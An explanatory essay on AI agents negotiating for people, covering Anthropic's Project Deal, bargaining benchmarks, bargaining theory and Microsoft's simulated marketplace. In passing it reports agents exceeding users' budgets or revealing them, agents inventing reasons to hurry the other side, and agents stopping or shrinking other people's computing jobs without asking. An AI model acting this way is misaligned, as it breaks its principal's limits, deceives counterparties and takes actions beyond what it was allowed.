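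In the real market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 from more than 500 listings. In one of the all-Opus markets, the seller's agent asked about $75 for a ten-year-old folding bike. The buyer's agent pointed to the worn tyres and a faulty latch and offered $55, and they settled on $65. When Haiku represented the seller, the same buyer got the bike for $38.

### What the better model was worth

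| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance of selling a listed item | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for an item that both models sold | $3.64 higher | 0.011 |
| Price received, allowing for the buyer's model | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid, allowing for the seller's model | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

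The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the model had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, so the higher chance of selling an item is just short of significant.

The first estimate compares each person's results in the two mixed markets, so it doesn't matter that some people had more attractive things to sell. The $3.64 estimate comes from 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other. The last two estimates use all 782 deals in the four markets. They compare the prices of the same item in different markets, which is possible for the 161 items that sold at least twice.

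A few dollars matter when the median price is $12 and the mean is $20.05. In the real market, 69 people made 186 deals, an average of about 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases each. With Opus instead of Haiku, the average participant would therefore gain about $7.20 as a seller and $6.60 as a buyer. The total, about $14, is roughly an eighth of the average participant's combined sales and purchases of about $117.

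Haggling skill was only part of the advantage. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65, while Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and sold it for $35. The $20 difference in asking prices was two thirds of the $30 difference in sale prices.

The blogger dgallitelli, drawing on Anthropic's technical appendix, lists the average price for each pairing of agents. This comparison is the most striking but also the least reliable.

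| Seller's agent | Buyer's agent | Average price | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | Opus | $18.63 | 115 |
| Opus | Haiku | $24.18 | 93 |
| Haiku | Opus | $18.84 | 104 |
| Haiku | Haiku | $19.69 | 52 |

Buyers with Haiku paid Opus sellers $5.55 more on average than buyers with Opus did, more than twice the $2.45 in the first table. But these averages cover different items, and a few snowboards could account for most of the gap, since five sales at $100 instead of $20 would raise an average over 93 deals by more than $4. Haiku sellers even appear to have done slightly better than Opus sellers against Opus buyers. The estimates that compare the same item in different markets are more reliable.

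### If everyone had Opus

The $14 is a transfer, because whatever an Opus seller gains on the price, the buyer loses. Anthropic's estimates imply that if both sides switch from Haiku to Opus, the seller's agent raises the price by $2.68 and the buyer's agent lowers it by $2.45, for a net increase of 23 cents. Since most people both buy and sell, even that largely cancels out.

This gives each user a reason to pay for an upgrade that does little for them as a group. Suppose Opus cost $10 more than Haiku for the week. Each participant would still gain $4 by upgrading, whatever the others did. If all 69 upgraded, prices would end up about where they started and everyone would be $10 poorer, apart from any gain from making more deals.

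That gain could be substantial, because an extra deal usually benefits both sides. The pairings in the second table add up to 364 deals, which must come from the two mixed markets, since the real market alone had 186 deals between Opus agents. That leaves 418 deals for the two all-Opus markets, which therefore averaged 209 each, compared with 182 in the mixed markets.

If the mixed markets were split evenly between the two models, Opus users took part in about 6.2 deals each and Haiku users in about 4.4. The average in the all-Opus markets was 6.1, so Opus users made about as many deals whether or not weaker agents were in the market. This suggests that Haiku users missed deals that a better agent would have made, rather than losing them to Opus users.

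This evidence is thin, because the two all-Opus markets had 186 and 232 deals, and that difference is larger than the one between the two kinds of market. If it holds up, equal access to a good agent would benefit people more here than in an all-pay auction. For example, if each extra deal left a person $5 better off, two extra deals would be worth $10, and that gain would remain when everyone upgraded.

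### Why the losers did not notice

After the experiment, participants rated the fairness of deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Participants rated their satisfaction with Opus's deals 0.2 points higher on a seven-point scale, but the difference was not significant. They also ranked their results from the four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher.

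Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. The ranking is weak support for this because the sample was too small. At least 20 of the 28 people would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be significant. Even if two thirds of all users preferred the better agent's results, a sample of this size would usually not show a significant preference. Preferring Haiku's results also need not be a mistake, since someone might happily pay $3 too much for a book they wanted.

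Haiku's deals were never carried out, because the real market used only Opus. Participants judged them from a list, and might have examined the prices more closely if their own money had been at stake. The fairness ratings are closer than the rankings, but an average near 4 can also result from deals that were unfair in opposite directions.

Users are unlikely to notice the difference between agents. The participants could compare four sets of results, but an ordinary user sees only one price for a used bike and doesn't know what another agent would have got. The gap also varied a lot from item to item. The p-value for the 44 items implies a standard deviation of about $9, against an average gap of $3.64. A person would have to sell nearly 30 items through both agents to be reasonably sure which was better, and the average participant sold fewer than three.

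This is a problem for any remedy that relies on users switching to a better agent. In most markets, customers who get poor service complain or leave, which pushes providers to improve. Someone who overpays by $2.45 for a second-hand lamp and thinks the price was fair will do neither. Providers would then compete on what users can see, such as a friendly manner or a quick sale, and could save money by using a weaker model without losing many customers.

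An independent tester could give the same instructions to several agents, as Anthropic did, and publish the prices they get, so that people know which agent to choose. This would not help people who can't afford the best agent, and if everyone used it, no one would have an advantage on price.

### Asking the agent to be tough

A user with a weaker agent might hope to compensate with better instructions. About 41% of participants told their agents to bargain aggressively, according to dgallitelli. One told the agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first", while another asked theirs to be nice because the other traders were colleagues.

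Aggressive instructions had no significant effect on whether items sold. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After adjusting for this, Anthropic estimates the difference at around $1, which is not significant. Aggressive buyers paid an estimated 56 cents more than others, which is also not significant. The cowboy example shows that the agents weren't ignoring their instructions.

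dgallitelli calls this kind of prompting a placebo, which goes too far. The margin of error on the buyers' estimate is about $4 either way, so tough instructions could have saved buyers $3 per item, more than Opus did, without the experiment detecting it. Participants also chose their own instructions, and people who ask for hard bargaining may differ from the rest in other ways. Anthropic itself notes some tension with *Agentic Interactions*, in which users' instructions did affect how well their agents performed.

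Anthropic's later experiment, *Project Swap* (2026), provides better evidence. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, told Claude briefly what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade with the others. Anthropic then re-ran every market dozens of times, assigning different models and instructions. Again, the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

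Anthropic found that the market in Project Swap fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented, and less because of how they traded. Participants ranked ten books, and Anthropic checked whether their agents would rank the books in the same order. The agents agreed with their principals on 61% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for a five-minute chat. In Project Deal, an agent had bought its principal the same snowboard he already owned. Giving everyone a stronger model would not supply this missing information.

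### What Project Deal cannot show about equal access

The participants were volunteers from an AI company, who presumably trust Claude more than most people do and know better how to talk to it. They traded with colleagues, using small sums that Anthropic had given them. Anthropic acknowledges that it didn't make the market especially competitive. In a more competitive market, companies might design their listings to attract agents, or trick an agent into revealing its principal's limits. If weaker models are easier to fool, the gap there could be much larger than $14.

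An agent's maker also partly chooses how hard a strong agent should press a weak one. Anthropic has been asking law firms how lawyers pursue a client's interests while respecting the other side, according to Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish report based on the Financial Times. Anthropic's choice could change the price gap even if the models' abilities stayed the same.

The experiment covered only two models, both from Anthropic, so it can't show how much agents from different companies would differ. Anthropic sells these models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the better one gets better results. According to dgallitelli, the company did not register its analysis in advance and has not released the data.

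Anthropic assigned the models at random, but it could observe prices only where two agents agreed on a deal, and those deals were not a random sample. If Opus found keener buyers, the estimates overstate how much better it haggles over a given sale. This matters less to the seller, who benefits equally from an extra $3 whether it comes from a keener buyer or harder bargaining. The comparison also leaves out items that only one model sold, which could shift the result in either direction.

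Random assignment makes the comparison between Opus and Haiku credible, but it also limits what the experiment can show about inequality, because rich and poor participants, or good and bad hagglers, were equally likely to get Opus. Outside the experiment, people would choose and pay for their agents. Agents would widen existing gaps if people who already get good deals bought the best ones, but the same $14 advantage could narrow those gaps if the most eager buyers were people who hate haggling.

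The experiment also lacked a market in which the same 69 people traded for themselves. Nearly half of those asked said they would pay for such an agent, which suggests they valued it, but not that it made their results more equal. Suppose that, without agents, the best hagglers in the office would have come out $30 ahead of the worst. If agents did all the bargaining, and the best hagglers got Opus while the worst got Haiku, the gap would be about $14, so the office would have become more equal even though the people with the better agent still came out ahead.

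## Negotiation experiments between AI models

Project Deal compared two Claude models in one office. Other researchers have run thousands of simulated negotiations between agents from several companies, with no real goods at stake. Their results bear on two opposed claims about the value of a better agent. The threshold claim is that agents soon become good enough at bargaining that more capability stops helping. The relative-lead claim is that an advantage over the other side always helps, however good both agents are.

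### Haggling over laptops, cars and houses

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over real electronics, vehicles and homes. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer's agent knew the buyer's budget. Every model played both roles against every model, including itself, on 50 products with five budgets each, for a total of about 20,000 negotiations.

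One experiment measured how mismatched agents affect prices, using DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models as the weak ones. When R1 played both sides, buyers got an average discount of 6.1%. Weak buyers facing R1 got 3.0% to 5.1%, while R1 got 11.3% to 17.4% from weak sellers. At these rates, two strong agents would settle on about $939 for a laptop listed at $1,000. Against a strong agent, a buyer with the weakest agent would pay about $970, and a seller with the weakest agent would receive about $827.

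The seller's profit falls by a larger percentage than the sale price. If the laptop cost $800 wholesale, the profit would fall from $139 to $27. Zhu and colleagues report that weak sellers earn 7% to 14% less, but those figures refer to the sale price, not the profit. They also mostly reflect house sales, because the average sale was worth more than $1 million.

The seller's model affected the discount much more than the buyer's did. The best and worst buyers' discounts differed by only 2.6 percentage points when the seller was GPT-3.5, while the choice of seller changed the discount by up to 14.9 points when the buyer was GPT-3.5. In this setting, a shop would gain more from a better agent than its customers would.

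OpenAI's o3 bargained hard and got the best prices overall, but it closed relatively few deals. GPT-4.1 earned the most total profit as a seller because it got good prices and reached agreement often.

Some agents also broke their instructions by exceeding their budgets. Qwen2.5-7B did so in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, while six of the nine models did so in less than 3%. This never happened when the budget was at least the retail price, so the risk falls on users with less to spend. But the test included budgets at or below the seller's cost, where the buyer usually should have walked away, so ordinary shopping would probably produce fewer violations. Some weak buyers instead kept haggling until the 30-round limit.

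With generous budgets, several weaker models revealed their budget when the seller asked, then paid more than the retail price. Average discounts were nearly nine percentage points smaller at the most generous budget than at the tightest. Part of that gap is automatic, since a buyer with $800 cannot pay $950. Still, someone using one of these agents would be wise to give it a spending limit below what they can afford.

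### A supply contract with a theoretical benchmark

Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers, according to MIT Sloan (2026). *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, by Liang and Xu, tests newer models on this kind of task. A manufacturer makes a product for $30 a unit and a shop resells it for $60. The shop knows whether to expect demand of about 80 units or about 40, but the manufacturer knows only that the two are equally likely. Their agents take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment. If they don't agree within ten rounds, neither side gets anything.

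Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. They compared the results with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side makes its best move given what it believes and updates its beliefs after every offer. The main experiment, of 2,160 negotiations, paired each model with itself.

| Model tier | Loss-making contracts | Share of possible surplus captured | Average rounds | Share left after the cost of delay |
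|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 19.2% | 91.0% | 2.75 | 65.4% |
| Mid-tier | 0.6% | 96.4% | 2.93 | 68.0% |
| Flagship | 0.0% | 98.9% | 3.25 | 65.3% |
| Equilibrium | 0.0% | 100% | 1.25 | 96.4% |

The baseline models were each company's older, cheaper ones. Two of them caused nearly all the loss-making contracts. GPT-4o-mini made such errors in 36% of its negotiations and Qwen2.5-14B in 20%, compared with only 2.9% for the third, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. The other two are not, but they are also the oldest models in the study, so it is hard to say whether reasoning or age explains the gap.

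In 79% of these cases, the buyer's agent agreed to pay more than the shop's expected revenue. If the shop expects to sell about 40 units for a total of $2,400, an offer of 60 units for $2,700 looks attractive at $45 each, but the shop would lose about $300. The manufacturer can check an offer more easily because it only has to multiply the quantity by $30.

These results support the threshold claim for costly errors. Mid-tier models almost never accepted a losing contract and captured 96% of the possible surplus, so a better model could add little. When delay was penalized, the flagships did no better than the baseline models because they bargained for longer. However, the penalty was severe, at 10% to 60% of a side's gain per round, so the last column is more of a stress test than a forecast.

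### Who gets the larger share

A model can be good enough to avoid bad contracts and still lose out to a better bargainer. Liang and Xu tested this by pairing GPT-5.2, a flagship model, with the smaller GPT-5-mini. The figures below are the buyer's share of the surplus.

| Seller's agent | Buyer uses GPT-5-mini | Buyer uses GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 41.9% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.2% | 37.9% |

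Buyers and sellers each got a larger share of the surplus by upgrading from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2, whichever model the other side used. Upgrading raised a buyer's share by 10.4 percentage points against a GPT-5-mini seller and 2.7 points against a GPT-5.2 seller. It raised a seller's share by 6.7 points against a GPT-5-mini buyer and 14.4 points against a GPT-5.2 buyer. When both upgraded, the buyer's share fell from 41.9% to 37.9%. Mixed pairs created about as much total surplus as matched pairs, so the better model mainly changed who received it. As in Project Deal, each side has a reason to pay for an upgrade that does little to increase their combined surplus.

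This is good evidence for the relative-lead claim, at least between these two models. Models from different companies are harder to rank. When the three flagships bargained with each other, Gemini 3 Pro took 67% of the surplus as a buyer and 48% as a seller, while GPT-5.2 took 55% as a buyer and 43% as a seller. Qwen3-Max did well as a buyer but kept only 27% as a seller, although when it bargained with itself, its deals were nearly as efficient as the others'.

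Gemini typically opened by claiming between 82% and 92% of the surplus, while Qwen's sellers tended to add a modest margin to their costs. Gemini also deviated furthest from equilibrium play, but this didn't hurt its results, because equilibrium play is the best response only to an opponent who plays it too. So an agent that bargains better than its opponent gets a better deal, but a buyer can't tell which agent will bargain better from the models' general ability.

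Specialised agents may widen the lead further. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 216 people, several frontier language models and custom Bayesian agents in a multiplayer trading game. People and language models earned similar totals within their own groups. The Bayesian agents earned the most, by making aggressive proposals that other players often rejected. Agents that match average human performance can evidently still earn more by bargaining better.

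There is less evidence on newer models. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu et al., 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, but always put the same model on both sides, so its results can't show whether the gap between strong and weak agents has narrowed since GPT-5.2.

### Patience and outside options

In theory, greater skill eventually stops giving an advantage. Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 bargaining model assumes two perfectly rational sides who take turns making offers and know each other's circumstances. Neither can outwit the other, so the split depends on how much each side loses by waiting.

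Let the surplus be 1. Each round of delay multiplies the value of a deal by δ_B for the buyer and δ_S for the seller, so a δ of 0.9 means a loss of 10%. Let x be the buyer's share when the buyer makes the offer, and y the seller's share when the seller does. The buyer has to offer only what the seller could get by refusing, which is y one round later, or δ_S·y now. The same reasoning applies to the seller, so

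x = 1 − δ_S·y and y = 1 − δ_B·x.

Substituting one into the other gives

x = (1 − δ_S)/(1 − δ_B·δ_S).

If each round of delay reduces the value of the surplus by 10% for both sides, a buyer who makes the first offer gets 53% of it. If the buyer loses only 5% per round, the buyer's share rises to 69%. On a used car with a surplus of $4,000, the buyer's extra patience is worth about $650, even though the two agents are identical.

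Wealth makes this kind of patience easier. A landlord with other income can leave a flat empty for a month, while a tenant whose lease is ending needs somewhere to live. When agents trade offers in seconds, each side loses almost nothing by waiting another round, but the split still depends on the ratio between their losses, so the buyer in the example would still get about two thirds.

An outside option, meaning the best deal available elsewhere, can matter just as much. Suppose the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get the same model from a dealer for $22,000. An even split puts the price at $20,000. If the buyer finds another car for $19,500, only $1,500 is left to divide, and an even split puts the price at $18,750. In Rubinstein's model the effect is smaller, because the seller only has to match the rival price of $19,500. Either way, the buyer saves at least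 $500 without a cleverer agent. People with cash and time to travel have more of these alternatives now, but a cheap agent could search for them on anyone's behalf.

Liang and Xu tested the effect of patience but not of outside options, which they set to zero. Both agents knew how much each side lost per round of delay. When the buyer lost 10% per round and the seller lost 60%, buyers got 71% of the surplus. When these rates were reversed, buyers got 40%. This effect is large but much smaller than in the predicted equilibrium, where buyers would get 91% and 13%. The agents split the surplus more evenly than predicted, which left the impatient side better off. If future agents bargain closer to the equilibrium, giving everyone better agents could increase the advantage of people who lose less by waiting.

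Patience, model tier, buyer type and who went first together explained only 15% of the variation in the buyer's share, and Liang and Xu attribute 90% of that explained portion to patience. Patience shifted the average a great deal, but individual negotiations still varied widely for other reasons, including the choice of provider, which the calculation left out.

A principal can also tell an agent to act more patient than the principal is. When delay cost the seller 30% per round, seven of the nine models earned more for sellers on average when told it cost 10%. The tactic might help a poorer principal hide an urgent need for money. But the experiment presented the false figure to the other agent as fact. A real opponent would have reason to doubt it, especially if every agent made the same claim.

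### When people write the instructions

*Agentic Interactions* shows how much difference the principal can make when everyone has the same agent. Participants wrote one set of instructions for buying a used Toyota Camry and another for selling it, with the $18,000 and $22,000 alternatives described above. Their bonus depended on the surplus their agents won, so they all had the same goal. They could rehearse as often as they liked before submitting.

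According to notes from a talk on *Agentic Interactions*, 73% of the variation in results came from differences between the people who wrote the instructions. Measured traits, such as demographics and negotiating experience, accounted for about 17%. The 73% figure probably overstates the importance of lasting skill, because each set of instructions was used in many negotiations. A single badly chosen phrase would therefore look like a consistent difference between people. To separate skill from chance, the researchers would need the same people to write new instructions several times.

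Unlike Project Deal, the study summarized in eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets* has a human comparison. eLLMo, which sells simulated shoppers, reports that 299 people used agents and 304 bargained for themselves. The variance of the outcomes was 16.5% higher with agents, so the typical distance from the average was only about 8% greater. Even splits fell from about 35% of deals to 14%. Delegation also changed who came out ahead, since women did worse than men when they sold for themselves but their agents did better than men's.

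Imas also reports, in slides on the study, that better models made little difference. This supports the threshold claim only if one side upgraded alone. If both sides changed models together, neither gained a lead, so the result would also fit the relative-lead claim.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes an international competition in which people designed prompts for negotiating agents. Vaccaro, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse, although many had assumed that a ruthless agent would win. Gemini's success with extreme opening offers is consistent with this, since an agent can make an extreme offer politely.

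Time to supervise the agent may be another advantage. Pan and colleagues ran 11,200 simulated negotiations in which one side's agent either worked from written preferences or could consult its user throughout. Consulting the user throughout raised that side's payout by 13.7% on average. Talking with the user only at the start raised it by 7.0%, and it did not rise when the user only sent messages like "I'll leave it to you". The gain disappeared in two games where the players had to divide several kinds of goods and find mutually useful trades.

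This suggests that busy people would get less from the same agent. But another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the user, so the supervised side had two models working for it. An inexperienced person might add much less. Claude Sonnet 5 gained only 1.7% from having a user, which was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues also found that agents with a user behaved badly towards the other side about twice as often, for example by inventing reasons to hurry, but did not earn more by doing so.

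### What could narrow the gap

The simplest remedy is an automatic check, in which a separate program calculates whether a contract would make a profit and blocks it if it wouldn't. Given the right figures, such a check would have stopped all 138 loss-making contracts in Liang and Xu's main experiment. They recommend one for weaker models, though they did not test it. For a shopper, the equivalent is a payment limit that the agent cannot override. Neither safeguard would help someone whose agent haggles badly but stays within the limits.

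Limiting agents to numeric offers is less promising. Liang and Xu repeated the main experiment without messages, so agents could exchange only quantities and payments. The agreement rate fell from 98.9% to 96.4%, and the share of the possible surplus captured fell from 95.4% to 92.8%. The buyer's share rose from 42% to 51% with GPT-5-mini, but it fell with two Gemini models and showed no clear change with five others. Differences between providers remained. Removing messages could still prevent what happened in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, where a seller talked a buyer's agent into revealing its budget.

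A marketplace could also match agents of similar ability. In the GPT experiment, a seller with GPT-5-mini kept 58% of the surplus against another GPT-5-mini, but only 48% against GPT-5.2. Matching would have protected that seller, but it would also have ruled out some trading partners. Matched agents can still divide the surplus unevenly. When Qwen3-Max bargained with itself, the buyer took 91%. A marketplace would therefore have to test how each pair of agents divides the surplus, with each agent as both buyer and seller.

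A public baseline agent would give everyone a free agent of a guaranteed standard. Suppose it performed like GPT-5-mini while some people paid for GPT-5.2, and the $4,000 surplus on the used car was split in the same proportions as in the supply contracts. Against GPT-5.2, a buyer with the public agent would get $108 less than one with the paid agent, and a seller would get $576 less. The public agent would prevent most loss-making deals, but it would have to improve along with the paid agents to keep these gaps from growing. It could also come with well-tested instructions, which would help people who write poor ones. But opponents could practice against the public agent thousands of times and learn when it concedes.

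Posted prices remove haggling altogether, so a customer with a better agent gets no better deal from a shop that charges everyone the same price. Practical Ecommerce points out that most online purchases are already made at posted prices, which limits what a stronger bargaining agent can gain.

But the seller chooses the posted price. Suppose a seller has two cars, each worth $18,000 as a trade-in, and two buyers who would pay up to $22,000 and $19,500. If each buyer bargains and splits the gain evenly with the seller, the cars sell for $20,000 and $18,750. With a posted price, the seller earns $3,000 by charging both buyers $19,500, or nearly $4,000 by charging just under $22,000 and selling one car. At the higher price, the second buyer gets no car and the first pays almost $2,000 more than with bargaining. If another dealer offers similar cars at $19,000, the seller has to come down to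 about that price. Posted prices therefore protect people with weak agents only where buyers can compare sellers, which takes much less skill than haggling.

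## Microsoft's simulated marketplace: the advantage of replying first

Comparing sellers protects a buyer only if the buyer's agent waits for more than one offer. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (*Magentic Marketplace*, 2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which AI agents acted for both customers and businesses. The customers' agents usually bought from whichever business replied first.

### From search to payment

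The simulated customers wanted either Mexican food or a contractor. Each asked for one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The larger version of the market had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented.

To buy something, a customer's agent first searches and gets a list of businesses with short descriptions. It then messages some of them to ask about prices and extras. A business's agent can answer with an order proposal listing items, quantities and prices. The customer's agent accepts a proposal by paying for it. The rules don't favour early proposals or force a quick decision.

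Bansal and colleagues valued an order at twice the average price of its items if it met all of the customer's requests, and at zero otherwise. The customer's gain is this value minus the price paid. If the items cost $15 on average, a customer whose agent gets everything for $12 gains $18. If the agent pays $12 at a restaurant without the outdoor seating the customer requested, the customer loses $12. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses.

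When the agents received the three best-matching businesses for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. Agents did worse when they had to find businesses themselves. Increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 cut welfare by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 4% with GPT-4o.

### The first proposal wins

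To test for order effects, the researchers gave customers' agents three identical businesses. The order of the search results made little difference to the leading models, which chose each position about equally often. The order in which proposals arrived made an enormous difference. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* web page gives these rates:

| Customer's model | Chose first proposal | Chose second | Chose third |
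|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at 10- to 30-fold, but their least biased result falls below that range. When GPT-4.1 hired contractors, it chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5.

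The exact ratios are uncertain. All these rates are multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably rests on about 15 purchases. GPT-4.1's 60% would then be nine purchases out of 15, which an agent choosing at random would match or exceed about 3% of the time. Chance can't explain the other models' 14 or 15 out of 15, so their bias is not in doubt.

It is less clear how much customers lose when their agents take the first offer. When three businesses are identical, taking the first offer loses nothing and saves time. The agents also knew the average price of what they were buying, so they could judge an offer to some extent without waiting for others. Always taking the first suitable offer would do about as well as choosing randomly among suitable businesses. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than that when they had good search results, so they must have been comparing prices to some extent.

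The habit probably does more harm when many of the businesses are unsuitable. Bansal and colleagues suspect this is one reason welfare fell as the lists got longer, because an agent that contacts a larger number of unsuitable businesses is more likely to receive a bad proposal early and accept it.

### How buyers' habits start a race among sellers

Suppose three contractors offer the same job at the same price, and the winner makes a profit of $100. If customers' agents chose at random, each contractor could expect $33. If the agents behave as GPT-4.1 did, the first contractor to reply can expect $60 and the last $13. Moving from last to first is worth $47 per job, so spending $10 of that on a faster agent is worthwhile. The other contractors then have to do the same. Once all three are equally fast, each can again expect $33, less the $10 it spends on speed.

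The buyers' habit of accepting the first offer has the same effect as a first come, first served rule, even though the marketplace itself doesn't reward speed. Giving every seller the same fast agent would equalize their chances, but sellers would still compete on speed, as in high-frequency trading. A contractor who approves each quote by hand would win hardly any jobs.

The race to reply first could also make offers worse. A seller can reply faster by using a smaller model, or by sending a standard quote before reading the request properly. Sellers also have less reason to cut prices if customers' agents are unlikely to compare offers.

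This race would be slower than the one on the London Stock Exchange. Language models take seconds to write a reply, and a customer's agent sees messages only when it checks for new ones. If it checks every ten seconds, offers that arrive two seconds apart will usually turn up in the same check, much as they would be grouped in a batch auction.

### Do newer models wait?

The models in Microsoft's test are more than a year old, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the timing test on models released in 2026. Studies of related model behavior give mixed results.

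In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) asked 28 models to choose between New York hotels. Only five nearly always took the hotel listed first, and all five were small open models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. The more capable models chose more consistently on price and quality. But the hotels appeared side by side, so the models didn't have to decide whether to wait for another offer. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found a strong bias towards earlier options among AI shoppers, so showing options side by side does not always prevent this bias.

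First offers can also influence the price. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), GPT and Gemini models traded with each other, and the first offer in the market pulled the other side's opening offers towards it. The other side was free to ignore that offer, unlike traders on the same side, who had to improve on it to make a deal.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) provides more direct evidence that newer agents act too soon. In one of its experiments, each member of a group had a personal assistant, and the assistants had to place a joint food order or book a trip. One member had a special request. The assistant that completed the order had almost always been sent this request, but in a third to a half of cases it completed the order before the message had entered its working context. The models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. This was partly due to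 the test software, which let an agent complete an order while messages were still waiting.

Newer models therefore seem fairly good at comparing offers they can see, but it is much less certain whether they wait for offers that have not yet arrived.

### Holding, shuffling and training

A marketplace could hold all proposals until a deadline and deliver them together. Because the customer's request starts the clock, businesses that can reply within, say, a minute would gain nothing by replying faster, whereas a faster trader keeps a small advantage in a batch auction for shares. Waiting a minute might irritate someone ordering lunch but wouldn't matter to someone hiring a builder.

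Paliskara and colleagues tested a similar rule. They reran group orders that had previously failed and blocked the purchase until the assistant had read all its waiting messages. Opus 5 honoured the special request in 46% of reruns without the block and 73% with it. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rate rose from 30% to 62%. The messages came from other assistants on the same side and were not competing offers, but the same block could work in a marketplace.

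Shuffling the held proposals would protect sellers from agents that prefer a particular place in the list, but would help customers less. If three suitable offers cost $10, $12 and $14, an agent that always takes the top one will pay $12 on average after shuffling, while an agent that compares them will pay $10. Shuffling also doesn't help if the agent sees each offer as it arrives and accepts the first.

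Training can teach an agent to compare buyers. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a seller's agent facing three buyers who opened with similar bids, between $9.00 and $10.50. Before training, the agent pursued the $10.50 bidder, whose budget was $25.40, and ignored the others, one of whom had a budget of $40.11. After training, it tried the list price of $34.99 on all three before choosing one. The untrained agent favored the highest opening bid, not the earliest, but the remedy for both mistakes is to compare buyers before committing.

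Customers gain from having an agent that compares offers, regardless of what other people's agents do, so this fix doesn't depend on everyone adopting it at once. As more agents compare offers, sellers gain less from replying first. But as in Project Deal, customers may not notice that their agent could have done better.

More comparison does not always help, either. When Gemini 2.5 Flash got 100 search results, it contacted nearly all the businesses, yet welfare fell from about 1,700 to 1,350. An agent that carefully compares three or four suitable offers may serve its user better than one that contacts every business.

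### One agent each, or one for everyone

People who compete for a shared resource could avoid racing each other by sending all their requests to a single shared agent. Paliskara and colleagues compared this arrangement with one in which each person had their own agent and the agents could message each other. The comparison covered 77 scenarios across four simulated settings.

The shared agent produced better results for the group in all four settings. The table gives the results for three of them.

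| Setting and measure | Opus 5, shared agent | Opus 5, one each | Sonnet 5, shared agent | Sonnet 5, one each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget: value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Programmers sharing a queue for a software release: value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Patients sharing a clinic's calendar: urgent patients booked in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

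In the fourth setting, group orders, the shared agent honoured the special request about twice as often. When separate agents could not message each other, results fell to 7% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

Separate agents failed in different ways. In the computing experiment, many did nothing, especially in larger groups. Among Sonnet 5 agents, 66% took some action in groups of four, but only 10% did in groups of sixteen. GPT-5.6 and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without asking, about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually produced more value in total, even though some people's jobs were stopped or shrunk. Another Claude model judged whether the owner had agreed, and the researchers did not check its judgements against people's.

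The clinic's calendar was full, so agents had to move a routine appointment to fit in an urgent patient. Opus 5 agents often booked the urgent patient for a later day instead, usually not for lack of information. Even when a patient's details came in over several calls, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end in 80% of the cases that Opus 5 missed.

Clear common rules helped the separate agents a great deal. Paliskara and colleagues told every clinic agent to insist on a same-day visit for urgent patients, to act on information from other callers and to book before ending the call. The success rate rose to 95% with Opus 5 and 92% with Sonnet 5, well above the shared agent's. This suggests that much of the separate agents' disadvantage came from having no agreed priorities. It doesn't prove that separate agents are better, because the shared agent did not get these instructions.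 In the computing experiment, separate agents also beat the shared agent in groups of four and eight when they had a lead agent with no jobs of its own that was told to rank jobs by value.

### Trusting a shared agent

A shared agent needs everyone's private information, such as every caller's symptoms at the clinic or which projects are in trouble in a laboratory. It would also decide who goes without. The group's total benefit can rise while one person gets nothing, so users would have to accept its priorities and believe that it applied them equally to everyone.

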